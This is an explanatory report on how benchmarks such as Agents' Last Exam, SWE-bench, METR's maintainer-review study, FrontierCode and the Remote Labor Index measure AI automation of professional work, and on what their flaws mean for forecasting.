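Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Exam*, tried to cover more occupations than GDPval without paying experts to grade. They grouped the occupations in the government's classification by the software-based work they involve and left out mainly physical ones, which gave 55 fields in 13 industries. In a talk transcribed in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), Sun and Han argued that earlier tests of AI agents concentrated on computing and mathematics, which account for about 7% of US jobs.

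More than 250 professionals contributed projects to the benchmark that they had already completed, which had often taken days or weeks. They included the input files, the software used and the expected result. Engineers turned each project into a task on a virtual computer, and a committee of experts checked it. Only 150 of the 1,490 tasks are public, to make it harder for developers to train on the benchmark. Sun and Han plan to rotate the tasks every six months.

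Each task must have a result that can be checked. Sun and colleagues would reject "design a game with monsters" because nobody could judge objectively whether a model had done it. They would accept a request to reproduce an existing game in a particular program, because a grader can give both versions the same inputs and compare the results. This makes grading more reliable, but it turns a design job into a copying job and removes the decisions about what the game should be, which a client and a designer would normally argue over. The tasks therefore come from real projects but cover only the parts that have a settled answer.

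In the June 2026 results, the best combination of model and agent software, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in Codex, completed only 24.0% of the tasks in full. It completed 38.1% of the easiest group, 22.7% of a group chosen to cover all the fields, and none of the hardest. Its average scores on these groups, which include partial credit, were much higher, at 64.7%, 36.0% and 11.2%, but forecasting A(t) requires the full-pass rate.

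Sun and colleagues also examined why Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 failed. In about three quarters of the failures, it had misunderstood the task or chosen the wrong approach, often because it lacked specialist knowledge. It tended to write its own quick scripts rather than use the software a professional would.

Reported scores have risen since. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra lists it at 59.3%, ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 55.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 53.6% and Claude Fable 5 at 48.7%, but does not state whether these are full-pass rates. Fable 5 had a full-pass rate of 22.0% in the June paper, so the new figures probably include partial credit and should not be read as a jump from 24% to 59%. The ranking of the four models is more useful than the size of the increase over the earlier results.

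### Thousands of tasks, judged by workers

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, sampled O\*NET much more widely than either benchmark but used much simpler tasks. The researchers, at MIT's FutureTech group, used GPT-4 to remove task statements for which a language model would cut the time needed by less than 10%. They then collected up to two examples of each remaining task in their sample, for a total of 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks. Each example was answered by five language models from a pool of 41.

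People with experience of the work confirmed that the example was realistic, then rated each answer from 1 to 9 as a manager would judge it. A score of 7 meant that the answer met the minimum standard without edits, 8 meant that it was as good as an average worker's, and 9 meant that it was better. Across more than 60,000 ratings, 60% of answers scored at least 7, 49.7% at least 8, and 27% scored 9.

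The 60% is closer to an acceptance rate than GDPval's win rate is, because raters judged whether an answer was good enough rather than whether it beat a professional's. But the manager was hypothetical and nobody had to use the answers, so the raters had less reason to look for hidden mistakes than someone responsible for the work.

The study's main finding is that a tenfold increase in task length lowered the success rate by only about 6.6 percentage points. For the leading models of mid-2024, the fitted curve fell from 67% on six-minute tasks to 44% on five-day tasks. Mertens and colleagues call this pattern a rising tide, in which AI improves at almost everything at once. The alternative is a crashing wave, in which AI goes quickly from failing to succeeding at tasks of a certain length. METR's results look more like the wave. When Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to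 METR's data, it was four times as steep as their own.

The two methods also imply very different time horizons. On the mid-2024 curve, success falls to 50% at a task length of roughly 20 hours, while METR put the horizon of o3, a stronger model from April 2025, at under two hours. Forecasters therefore cannot assume that a model's time horizon on one set of tasks applies to another.

Mertens and colleagues checked several possible reasons why their curve is flatter than METR's. Leaving the shortest tasks out of METR's data hardly changed its curve. Errors in the workers' estimates of how long tasks take would flatten a curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference. They think a more likely reason is that their tasks are less exact and draw on a wider mix of skills.

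Their method may also have removed what makes long tasks hard. Every example had to fit in a self-contained prompt, with no files to open, software to operate or colleagues to consult, and the models had to answer in 700 words or fewer. A five-day job usually takes that long because the person has to find things out, wait and redo work. Much of the job is done once somebody has put all the necessary information into a prompt. The word limit probably didn't flatten the curve, because it should have hurt long tasks more than short ones and made the curve steeper, and most answers were well below the limit.

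Among occupational groups, installation, maintenance and repair had the highest success rate, at 69.0%, and legal work the lowest, at 49.8%. The study included only the parts of a mechanic's job that a text answer could help with, so the higher rate does not mean that AI is closer to replacing mechanics than lawyers.

Unlike exposure scores, these results can be used to forecast dates, because the researchers tested models released at different times. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the leading models' success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If that trend continues, Mertens and colleagues project that models will succeed on 88% to 97% of such text-based tasks by 2030, depending on task length. They treat this as a fast scenario because growth in computing power may slow. The projection also depends on the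 shape of the success curve near 100%, where they have almost no data. It covers only tasks that GPT-4 classified as ones a language model could help with, so it forecasts success on a favorable part of the work rather than A(t).

### Whether to sample the whole economy

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, considers it a mistake to build a benchmark from shares of GDP or from O\*NET. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) explain that they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors where the most capable models are worth their price. Their benchmark, also called GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 domains, including chip design, cybersecurity, law, quantitative trading and AI research. It deliberately omits government, real estate and insurance.

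The best model scored 12% when GDPx came out at the start of November 2026. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 26, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 16.4%. Safety filters that block some requests about biology and cybersecurity lowered both scores.

Kan and colleagues are right that developers may learn little about the most advanced models from a broad benchmark, because if most of its tasks are easy for all of those models, it cannot separate the best from the second best. They are also right that AI's effects are uneven, and someone forecasting AI companies' revenue should give more weight to the customers likely to pay.

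Their argument that many tasks already cannot justify paying for Fable 5.2 is weaker. For the work in GDPval, the model's fee was a small part of the cost. A professional's time on an average published task was worth $361 and reviewing a model's attempt cost $86, while GPT-5's attempt cost less than a dollar. Newer models cost more to run, but on Agents' Last Exam the average attempt by a leading agent still cost only $3 to $10, for projects that took professionals days or weeks. The model's price would matter more for small jobs, which make up much of many people's days.

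The larger problem is that GDPx doesn't measure how much of all work AI could take over. A forecast of that has to include jobs such as county clerk and insurance adjuster, whether or not AI companies will make much money from them. A 19% score on difficult tasks in 11 domains gives almost no information about those jobs, and AI may well be doing better at them.

Benchmarks can also select tasks for difficulty. *GDP.xlsx* (2026), a benchmark of spreadsheet tasks, had each contributor start from work that leading models had already failed at. This leaves room for models to improve, but a low score on such a test partly reflects how the tasks were chosen.

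A benchmark that covers occupations equally still needs weighting. GDPval publishes five tasks per occupation, so a small occupation influences the result as much as a large one. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) corrects for this by giving each sector its share of GDP and dividing that share among the sector's occupations by employment. Sales and management then count most. Such weights are easy to change after the test, so one broad set of results can be used to forecast both revenue and working hours, but no weighting can make up for industries that the benchmark left out.

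### A finer list for AI research

Broad coverage limits detail, as O\*NET's treatment of AI research shows. The closest occupation is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", which has 15 tasks. The first is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) points out that almost everything an AI engineer does could fall under that description. If a model became much better at writing code for experiments but no better at deciding which experiments to run, a forecaster using these tasks could not record the difference.

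Epoch AI's researchers, Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho, therefore drew up their own list in June 2026. It has six categories that follow the research cycle, divided into subcategories and more than 60 tasks. The category for running things, for instance, includes watching training runs for problems, keeping large groups of computers working, and keeping the finished model available to users. The researchers split a task whenever they thought AI would automate its parts at very different times. The same rule is useful for sorting an organization's tickets, because a category that mixes easy and hard work will show a partial success rate that isn't accurate for either kind.

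Each task has a rating for how far current AI automates it. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 2, it speeds up parts of the task while a person does most of the work. At 4, it does most of the task under supervision, and at 5, it needs little or no human involvement. Only a 5 would clearly count toward A(t), since a supervisor at level 4 still has to correct the AI. Such ratings are more informative than exposure scores because they describe what AI does now, and repeating them would produce a trend.

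For now, the ratings are the authors' judgments, which they call quite subjective. They suggest surveying AI researchers or sorting companies' usage logs into the categories, as Anthropic has done with O\*NET tasks. The list also doesn't record how long tasks take, so one that takes up half of a researcher's week counts the same as one that takes ten minutes. And it describes research as people do it, which includes tasks that AI systems might not need to do. Epoch AI's example is writing a memo to summarize results, which might be unnecessary if AI systems can share their findings with one another in other ways. A forecaster who waits for AI to master every task on the list could therefore be waiting for progress on tasks that are no longer needed.

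## Issue trackers turned into benchmarks

Software projects keep records of work that people requested and then did, so a benchmark builder can take test tasks from those records instead of hiring experts to write them. SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark of this kind, uses pull requests from public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, reviews it and either merges it into the code or sends it back.

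### From a closed issue to a test

SWE-bench pairs a GitHub issue with the merged pull request that fixed it and with tests that fail before the change and pass after it (Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan, 2026, *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*).

Suppose a user reports that a photo program crashes when a file name contains a space. A volunteer fixes the program and adds a small test that opens a file called "summer holiday.jpg". To turn this into a benchmark task, the builder checks that the test fails on the code from before the fix and passes once the fix is applied, which shows that the test can detect the crash. The AI gets the old code and the text of the issue, but not the fix or the test. A program then runs the volunteer's test on the AI's version of the code, along with older tests to check that nothing else broke.

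The human solutions to these tasks are public, so the people running the benchmark have to hide them. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that Epoch cuts off network access and deletes the project's history after the issue.

Early versions of SWE-bench included tasks that no model could have solved. OpenAI therefore created SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks from 12 Python projects. A group of 93 software developers screened the tasks, with three reviewing each one to check that the issue was clear and the tests were fair. Even so, Epoch AI estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks had errors, and it now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

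### What the filters remove

Each step in this process leaves out part of the tracker.

| Filter | What it discards |
|---|---|
| A maintainer merged a fix | Issues that nobody has fixed, that people still dispute, that duplicate other issues, or that a discussion settled without new code |
| The fix has a link to the issue | Changes that people made without opening an issue, and fixes whose link nobody recorded |
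| Some tests fail before the fix and pass after it | Fixes without tests, and work that tests rarely cover, such as documentation, visual design and advice |
| The old code still runs | Tasks that need a network connection or versions of other software that no longer work together |
| Reviewers consider the issue clear and the tests fair (Verified only) | Vague requests, and requests that make sense only to people who followed an earlier conversation |

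These filters can remove much of a project's work. Three of the ten Microsoft bugs that Aranda and Venolia studied were closed without a fix, so they could not have become SWE-bench tasks. In Maven, about 76% of commits had no link to a ticket, which would rule out most of that project's changes.

The result is survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that got through a selection. Suppose 20 of a project's 100 tickets pass every filter, and an AI solves 16 of them. Its benchmark score is 80%, but nobody has tried it on the other 80 tickets, so it might be able to solve anywhere from 16 to 96 of the 100.

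The bias probably makes AI look better than it would on the whole tracker, although some of the discarded entries would be easy for it. Spotting a duplicate report or answering a question about how a program works may take less skill than writing a fix. Disputed issues are harder, because somebody has to get people to agree on what the program should do. Every SWE-bench issue also describes a problem that maintainers agreed to fix, so the right response is always to change the code. In a real tracker, the right response is sometimes to explain that the software is working as designed. SWE-bench doesn't penalize an AI that always changes the code, but that habit would annoy the maintainers of a real project.

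The surviving tasks also tend to be small. In a sample of 95 SWE-bench Verified issues, the human fixes changed about 17 lines on average, and Shayanfar and colleagues note that most of the benchmark's fixes involve a single file. A system that scores high on these tasks may therefore automate few of the working hours that A(t) counts.

### Broken tasks

By early 2026 the leading score on SWE-bench Verified was rising slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the remaining failures, OpenAI audited 27.6% of the tasks, choosing ones that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that rejected working solutions, according to *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*.

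That is at least 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that solved every task except these would score about 84%, only three points above the best score at the time. A forecaster who saw scores flatten in 2025 and concluded that AI progress on software was slowing would have mistaken a limit of the test for a slowdown.

OpenAI also found evidence of contamination, meaning that the models had seen the tasks or their solutions during training. It stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks. A program builds the tasks from the history of feature changes in public and private projects. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

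OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro too, and reported the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter read the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated each of these inside the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision, classifying 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) as broken. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task and classified 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

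It sorted the flaws into four kinds:

- Overly strict tests check details of the solution that the task never mentions. In one SWE-bench Verified task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so they crash if the model has given its function another name.
- Underspecified prompts leave out requirements that the tests enforce and that a model could not reasonably work out. One pull request in SymPy, a mathematics program, fixed three separate issues. The SWE-bench Verified task made from it describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the problem described and then failed on the other two.
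- Low-coverage tests check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass.
- Misleading prompts point the model toward the wrong behavior or contradict the tests.

Low-coverage tests make scores too high, while the other flaws mostly make them too low. The engineers chose low coverage as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents for only 4.1%, so the agents may have missed many cases where incorrect work passes.

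The audit doesn't overturn the conclusion that models improved a lot. If 30% of the 731 tasks are broken, 219 are broken and 512 are sound. At the start of the eight months, the best model passed 170 tasks, so it solved at most 33% of the sound ones. The later score of 80.3% means passing 587 tasks. Even if that model passed all 219 broken tasks, it must also have passed at least 368 sound ones, or 72%. This calculation can't rule out contamination, since a model could also pass a sound task by remembering its solution.

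OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro and traced the benchmark's flaws to the original purpose of its material. People wrote the issues and pull requests to collaborate, often in long exchanges between maintainers and contributors. A contributor who doesn't understand an issue can ask which version of the program crashed or whether the old behavior has to keep working. The answer may be recorded only in a chat or remembered by the contributor, leaving the written issue as vague as before.

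A benchmark that gives the AI only this text therefore leaves out a normal part of the job, which is asking questions. The AI has to guess, and the test may penalize a sensible guess. Cleaning up the text solves that problem but creates another for forecasters, because people don't usually write complete and unambiguous issues in their trackers. Shayanfar and colleagues cite experiments in which the number of SWE-bench Verified tasks that agents solved depended on how much information they received and whether they could ask for more. An organization that tests AI on its own tickets would learn more if someone could answer the AI's questions, as a colleague would.

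OpenAI hopes experienced developers will now build benchmarks from tasks written to test models. These tasks should be fairer, but they will reflect what experts think makes a good test rather than what people asked for.

### Whether a maintainer would merge it

Even a sound test checks only part of what makes a fix acceptable. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (March 2026), METR asked maintainers to review AI solutions to SWE-bench Verified tasks as if they were ordinary pull requests.

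METR recruited four active maintainers. Two worked on scikit-learn, a machine learning library, one on Sphinx, a documentation generator, and one on pytest, a testing tool. Together, these projects supplied 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The solutions came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in mid-2024, to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025.

The maintainers reviewed 296 AI pull requests, of which 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. METR counted every solution that failed the tests as one maintainers would reject, and used the 31 failures to check this assumption. These covered 27 issues, and the tests had rejected a valid solution on only one of them.

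The maintainers reviewed each pull request on GitHub, in a private copy of the project as it was at the time of the issue. They did not know who or what had written the pull request. They either accepted it or requested changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how close it was to being ready to merge. METR made the conditions somewhat generous to the AI by deleting leftover debugging files and telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests, even though a project would normally require tests.

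Because reviewers differ, METR also had the maintainers review 47 of the original human solutions. All 47 had previously been merged, but the maintainers accepted only 68%. They still judged the human solutions to be 90% of the way to mergeable on average, so many of the rejections were probably over small matters of taste.

METR uses the 68% as a human baseline and divides the AI's acceptance rate by it. In an example with round numbers close to the study's averages, an AI attempts 100 issues, its solutions pass the tests on 58, and the maintainers accept 23. The raw gap between the test pass rate and the acceptance rate is 35 points. Dividing 23% by 0.68 gives an adjusted acceptance rate of 34%. The human solutions passed all the tests, so the AI's test pass rate stays at 58%, and the gap shrinks to 24 points.

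Across the five models, the gap averaged 34.9 points before adjustment and 24.2 after. METR concludes that, even after the adjustment, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests.

The 68% baseline comes from only 47 solutions, and the usual 95% confidence interval around it runs from about 55% to 81%. With the round numbers above, those limits would put the adjusted gap between 16 and 30 points, so the existence of a gap is more certain than its size.

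Which figure to use depends on the forecast. The raw rate is closer to aᵢ, which allows no rework, but a good deal of human work also fails by that standard. The adjusted rate is better for comparing AI with people, although it favors the people. The human solutions had been reviewed before they were merged, so contributors had probably already corrected mistakes that reviewers found, while the AI had one attempt and no feedback. People's first drafts would presumably have scored below 68%.

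Maintainers rejected solutions for poor code quality, such as verbose code or violations of the project's style rules, for breaking other parts of the program, or for failing to fix the reported problem. The mix of reasons changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing solutions failed to do what the issue required. With Claude Opus 4, many solutions that would have failed the tests earlier fell short only on code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models.

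METR also looked at whether the gap was growing. Its main estimate is that test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance by maintainers, but the result is fragile.

| Analysis | Average gap (points) | Faster yearly rise in test scores (points, with standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted for the human baseline | 24.2 | 9.6 (5.5) |
| Not adjusted | 34.9 | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Adjusted, only models that were the best at release | 20.6 | 4.1 (12.1) |
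| Adjusted, scikit-learn only | 18.3 | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Adjusted, Sphinx only | 23.3 | 21.4 (7.6) |

The gap is at least 18 points in every analysis. The difference in growth almost disappears if the sample includes only the best models of their time, and it reverses on scikit-learn. METR calls the evidence that maintainers' acceptance is rising more slowly weak, so the study can't settle whether a forecaster could correct for the gap by a fixed amount.

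METR does not claim that the models were incapable of satisfying a maintainer, since better prompts or a round of feedback might have fixed many of the quality problems. It also notes that, unlike in real review, the maintainers had none of the automatic checks that projects usually run, the issues were old, and the reviewers could have recognized some of the human solutions. Maintainers' standards may also change as AI writes more of the code they review. The newest model in the study came out more than a year ago, so the 24 points describe the models of 2024 and 2025.

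METR had made a smaller comparison of tests with human review before, using 18 tasks and one model. METR's own staff reviewed the code and knew that an AI had written it. The AI's work also did much worse under human review in that comparison, but the size of the drop isn't comparable with the later study because the earlier tasks were much bigger. Their human solutions averaged over 500 changed lines, compared with 17 in the later study.

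In an early 2025 experiment, METR found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI than without it. METR thinks that result is slightly less surprising if many AI solutions that pass the tests still need work.

### Scoring for mergeability

Having maintainers review every solution is slow and would have to be repeated for each new model. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tried to write down the maintainers' judgment in advance so that a program could apply it. They work at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, and released the benchmark in June.

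More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks based on their own projects, 36 in all, and spent over 40 hours on each task. They chose the tasks by hand, sometimes from a series of related pull requests or from a request that never went through the tracker. Choosing by hand avoids some of SWE-bench's filters, but it makes the selection depend on each maintainer's idea of a good test. The instructions are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, and the AI also gets the project's rules on style and testing.

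Each maintainer also wrote the criteria for their tasks. Some are blockers, meaning a maintainer would refuse to merge a solution that failed them. Others, such as readability, affect the score but would not stop a merge. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

A grading program runs ordinary tests and also runs the AI's own tests on the old, broken code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there has not detected the problem. The grading also checks whether the AI changed files it had no reason to touch. A language model judges qualities such as style. It also adapts the tests when a correct solution uses different names from the original, which addresses the overly strict tests that OpenAI found in SWE-Bench Pro. To find flaws in the grading, the author of each task tries to pass with a deliberately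 bad solution and to fail with a good one.

A task from a C++ project shows how strict the blockers can be. The AI has to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout the code. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and the old method for the rest. This prints the same text in the same place as a correct solution, so an ordinary output test would not catch it. But if somebody later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, the lines would be separated. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the solution scored zero. In a real review, the maintainer could have asked for the change in one sentence, and the AI might have fixed it in a minute.

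Claude Opus 4.8 led the first results with 51.8% on the full set of 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Version 2.0 followed in October. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that, compared with version 1.1, the new tasks come from 55% more projects and have 43% more blockers, and their reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1, hardest 100 tasks | FrontierCode 2.0 | Difference (points) |
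|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

Because the two versions have different tasks and criteria, a forecaster should not join their scores into one trend. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* lists them as separate benchmarks. Grok 4.7 trailed the leader by seven points on the old tasks and by 17 on the new ones, so the estimated gap between two models depends heavily on which tasks are in the test.

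The scores are also not acceptance rates. A model that cleared the blockers on 60 of 100 tasks and met three quarters of the weighted criteria on each of those would score 45%, although a maintainer would have merged 60 of its solutions. Since no solution can score more than 100%, a model's score can't exceed the share of tasks on which it clears the blockers. A(t) requires this share, which Cognition reports separately as the pass rate.

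Version 2.0 puts more weight on what Cognition calls thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that aren't stated but that an AI should be able to infer from the instructions and the code. For example, if an issue describes a bug in one part of a program and the same bug exists in a similar part, the AI should fix both. OpenAI counted something similar as a flaw in SWE-Bench Pro, where the tests enforced requirements that the task left out. The difference is whether someone could reasonably have inferred the requirement. People who know the code well will infer more than newcomers, as the maintainers did with METR's one-sentence issue about bootstrapping.

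The 45.5% figure also doesn't measure the gap between AI and human developers. In 80% of the version 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the pull request that the project merged. Some differ because Cognition's checks found cases that the original handled badly, and one check found a security hole in the merged code. The merged human pull requests might therefore fail some of the criteria. A baseline like METR's, made by scoring the original human pull requests by the same rules, would make FrontierCode easier to interpret.

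Cognition has a commercial interest in the results, because it sells coding agents and trains its own models. It keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, which also prevents outsiders from checking them. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) used version 1.1 to argue that its new model scored within a point of Claude Fable 5.1 and cost 64% less. Seven weeks later, SWE-2 scored about half as high as Claude Opus 5.5 on version 2.0. Still, Cognition doesn't seem to have trained SWE-2 narrowly for its own benchmark, because SWE-2 led Kimi K3, the model it was built from, by about six points on both versions.

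Maintainers also accept or decline pull requests that AI agents submit to real projects, and those decisions have consequences that a rubric's do not.

### What makes an issue hard for an agent

In *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, Al-Haque and Johnson (2026) analyzed an agent's attempts at 45,769 tasks from 1,553 projects. The agent used Qwen3-Coder, an open model, and tried each task 4.8 times on average. It succeeded every time on 49.8% of tasks, failed every time on 32.5%, and had mixed results on the other 17.7%. For an organization that can run only a limited number of trials, this suggests trying many different tickets instead of repeating a few.

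Al-Haque and Johnson then trained statistical models to predict whether the agent would solve a task from features of the human solution, the project and the wording of the issue. Given one task the agent solved and one it did not, the best model would identify the solved one about 86% of the time. The most useful predictors were how many separate places the solution had to change and how large the project was.

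Wording made a noticeable difference mainly for tasks of medium difficulty. This may understate the effect of ambiguity in an ordinary backlog, because every task in the data had tests that could decide whether a solution was right, which would have excluded the vaguest requests. The results also come from a single model, and stronger ones may fail for other reasons.

Shayanfar and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with different models. They ran six combinations of model and agent software, from the Claude and Qwen families, on 2,487 tasks from five benchmarks, and described each human solution with three measures:

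- Spread is how widely the change is distributed across the project's files and folders.
- Novelty is the number of added lines divided by the number of added and deleted lines. A change that only adds code scores 1 and one that only deletes code scores 0.
- Centrality reflects how much of the rest of the program is connected to the changed code, how often people have edited those files recently, and how complex they are.

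The agents tended to solve tasks whose solutions had low spread and touched less central code. Novelty had no consistent relationship with success.

The benchmarks also differed much more than their labels suggested. Three of the five test whether an AI can add a feature. In FEA-Bench, the AI adds new functions and gets hints about their names and inputs. In FeatBench, it only changes existing functions and gets no such hints. In FeatureBench, it has to restore a feature after at least 100 lines have been deleted from a working program. Every pair of the five differed on at least two of the three measures, so a high score for "feature implementation" on one is weak evidence of how well an AI will do on another, or on a company's own features.

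A team can calculate the same measures for its completed tickets and check whether its changes resemble those in a benchmark before relying on the benchmark score. It can't do this for its backlog, because the measures describe solutions that nobody has written yet. Somebody who knows the code would have to guess which files each ticket will affect, and Shayanfar and colleagues did not test how accurate such guesses are.

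## Paid freelance projects as test tasks

Clients who hire freelancers usually write down more of what an outsider needs than people who write internal tickets, because they are explaining the job to a stranger rather than to a colleague who can ask what they mean. They also pay for the work, which is good evidence that they wanted it, and graders can compare the finished product with an AI's version. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, chose freelance work for a benchmark because each project is self-contained and has a clear brief, price and deliverable.

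OpenAI had already built SWE-Lancer (2025), a benchmark of freelance coding jobs that clients had paid for. It kept each job's price, so it could express a model's score in dollars. The title of its paper is a question about whether leading models could earn $1 million.

### Building the Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers work far beyond software. The researchers, most of them at Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, collected 240 projects in 23 of the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a large online marketplace for freelancers. One client wanted five short 3D animations to show off a new pair of earbuds. Another wanted a web game in which players merge falling objects into bigger ones.

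The projects took more than 6,000 hours in total and were worth over $140,000. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages, 28.9 hours and $633, are much higher because of a few very large projects.

To find the projects, the researchers advertised jobs on Upwork in 43 categories and paid the people they hired for samples of past work. These 358 freelancers supplied 550 projects, at an average of $41 each, and reported how long each project had taken and what it had cost. The researchers also commissioned a few projects and got permission to use some they found online. They then discarded more than half of the projects they had collected.

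Most of their rules excluded work that an AI working alone would probably find hard. They left out work that depends on talking to the client, such as tutoring, or that requires a team, such as project management. They also dropped open-ended contracts, physical work, jobs that involve a client's live systems, and work whose results take time to appear, such as search engine optimization. Deliverables had to open in a web-based viewer, which ruled out desktop and mobile apps.

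One rule had the opposite effect. The researchers excluded content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects, so they would have added little information. This is reasonable for a benchmark meant to track progress, but it means the score underestimates how much freelance work AI can do.

The researchers also completed the briefs by asking freelancers for missing details and materials, and arranged each brief under three headings: the work, the materials provided and the deliverables. The AI could therefore start with information that the original client had explained partway through the job. The instructions to the AI included "Do not ask any questions."

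### Grading against the freelancer's work

Three graders read each project's brief, open the files and compare the AI's deliverable with the freelancer's. Each grader judges whether the AI's work is worse and a reasonable client would reject it, as good and the client would accept it, or better. The automation rate is the share of projects where the majority rates the AI's work as good or better.

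Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists for each project. They dropped the checklists because work could meet every item and still look unprofessional, especially in design. Graders now judge the work as a whole and are told to overlook any kind of minor flaw in the AI's version that the freelancer's version also has.

The automation rate is close to the aᵢ that a forecast of A(t) needs, because it measures whether a client would accept the work as delivered. It is stricter in that graders must fail a logo slightly worse than the freelancer's, even though a client might happily accept it for two dollars. Graders also know which version is the AI's. There is no figure for how often a second freelancer's work would match the first one's, but judging by METR's 68% baseline for human code, it would probably be below 100%.

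Graders agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that they graded accurately, because almost every project failed. Two graders who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree 95% of the time. The researchers provided better evidence by rechecking every success and regrading 50 random projects, where they found none that graders had wrongly failed. But a sample of 50 can't rule out an error rate as high as 5.8%, more than twice the best score at the time.

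### Why the first agents failed

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects. GPT-5's rate was 1.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 0.8%. Mazeika and colleagues sorted the problems graders cited in about 400 evaluations into four groups, and some deliverables had more than one problem.

| Problem | Share of deliverables | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Childlike drawings made of basic shapes, or robotic voice-overs |
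| Incomplete work | 35.7% | A video of 8 seconds when the brief wanted 8 minutes |
| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% | Empty files, or files in the wrong format |
| Inconsistencies | 14.8% | A house that looks different in each 3D view |

The agents mostly knew what the client wanted but could not produce it, and often could not see that they had failed. Few of these failures had much to do with ambiguity or missing context, whereas missing context was the main problem with GDPval's shortened prompts. The two benchmarks therefore test different weaknesses, and an improvement on one may not carry over to the other.

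The successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts. Agents separated vocals from a recording, for example, and designed Halloween advertisements for a food company.

### From 2.5% to 21%

The best score has risen quickly since then. Each project is worth about 0.4 percentage points.

| Published | Agent | Automation rate | Projects (of 240) |
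|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| By late October 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |
| By late October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| By late October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |

The July scores come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the October scores come from the leaderboard of Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm. Many reports, including the newsletter Import AI (2026), give Fable 5's score as 16.1%, the figure first published in July. US export controls had interrupted the testing after 218 of the 240 projects, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22, its score would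 have been 14.6%.

The benchmark's results page, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, gives no confidence intervals. If the 240 projects were a random sample, the usual 95% interval around Opus 5.5's score would run from about 16% to 26%. Opus 5.5's one-project lead over GPT-6 Astra could easily be chance, but the rise from six projects to 51 is far too large to be.

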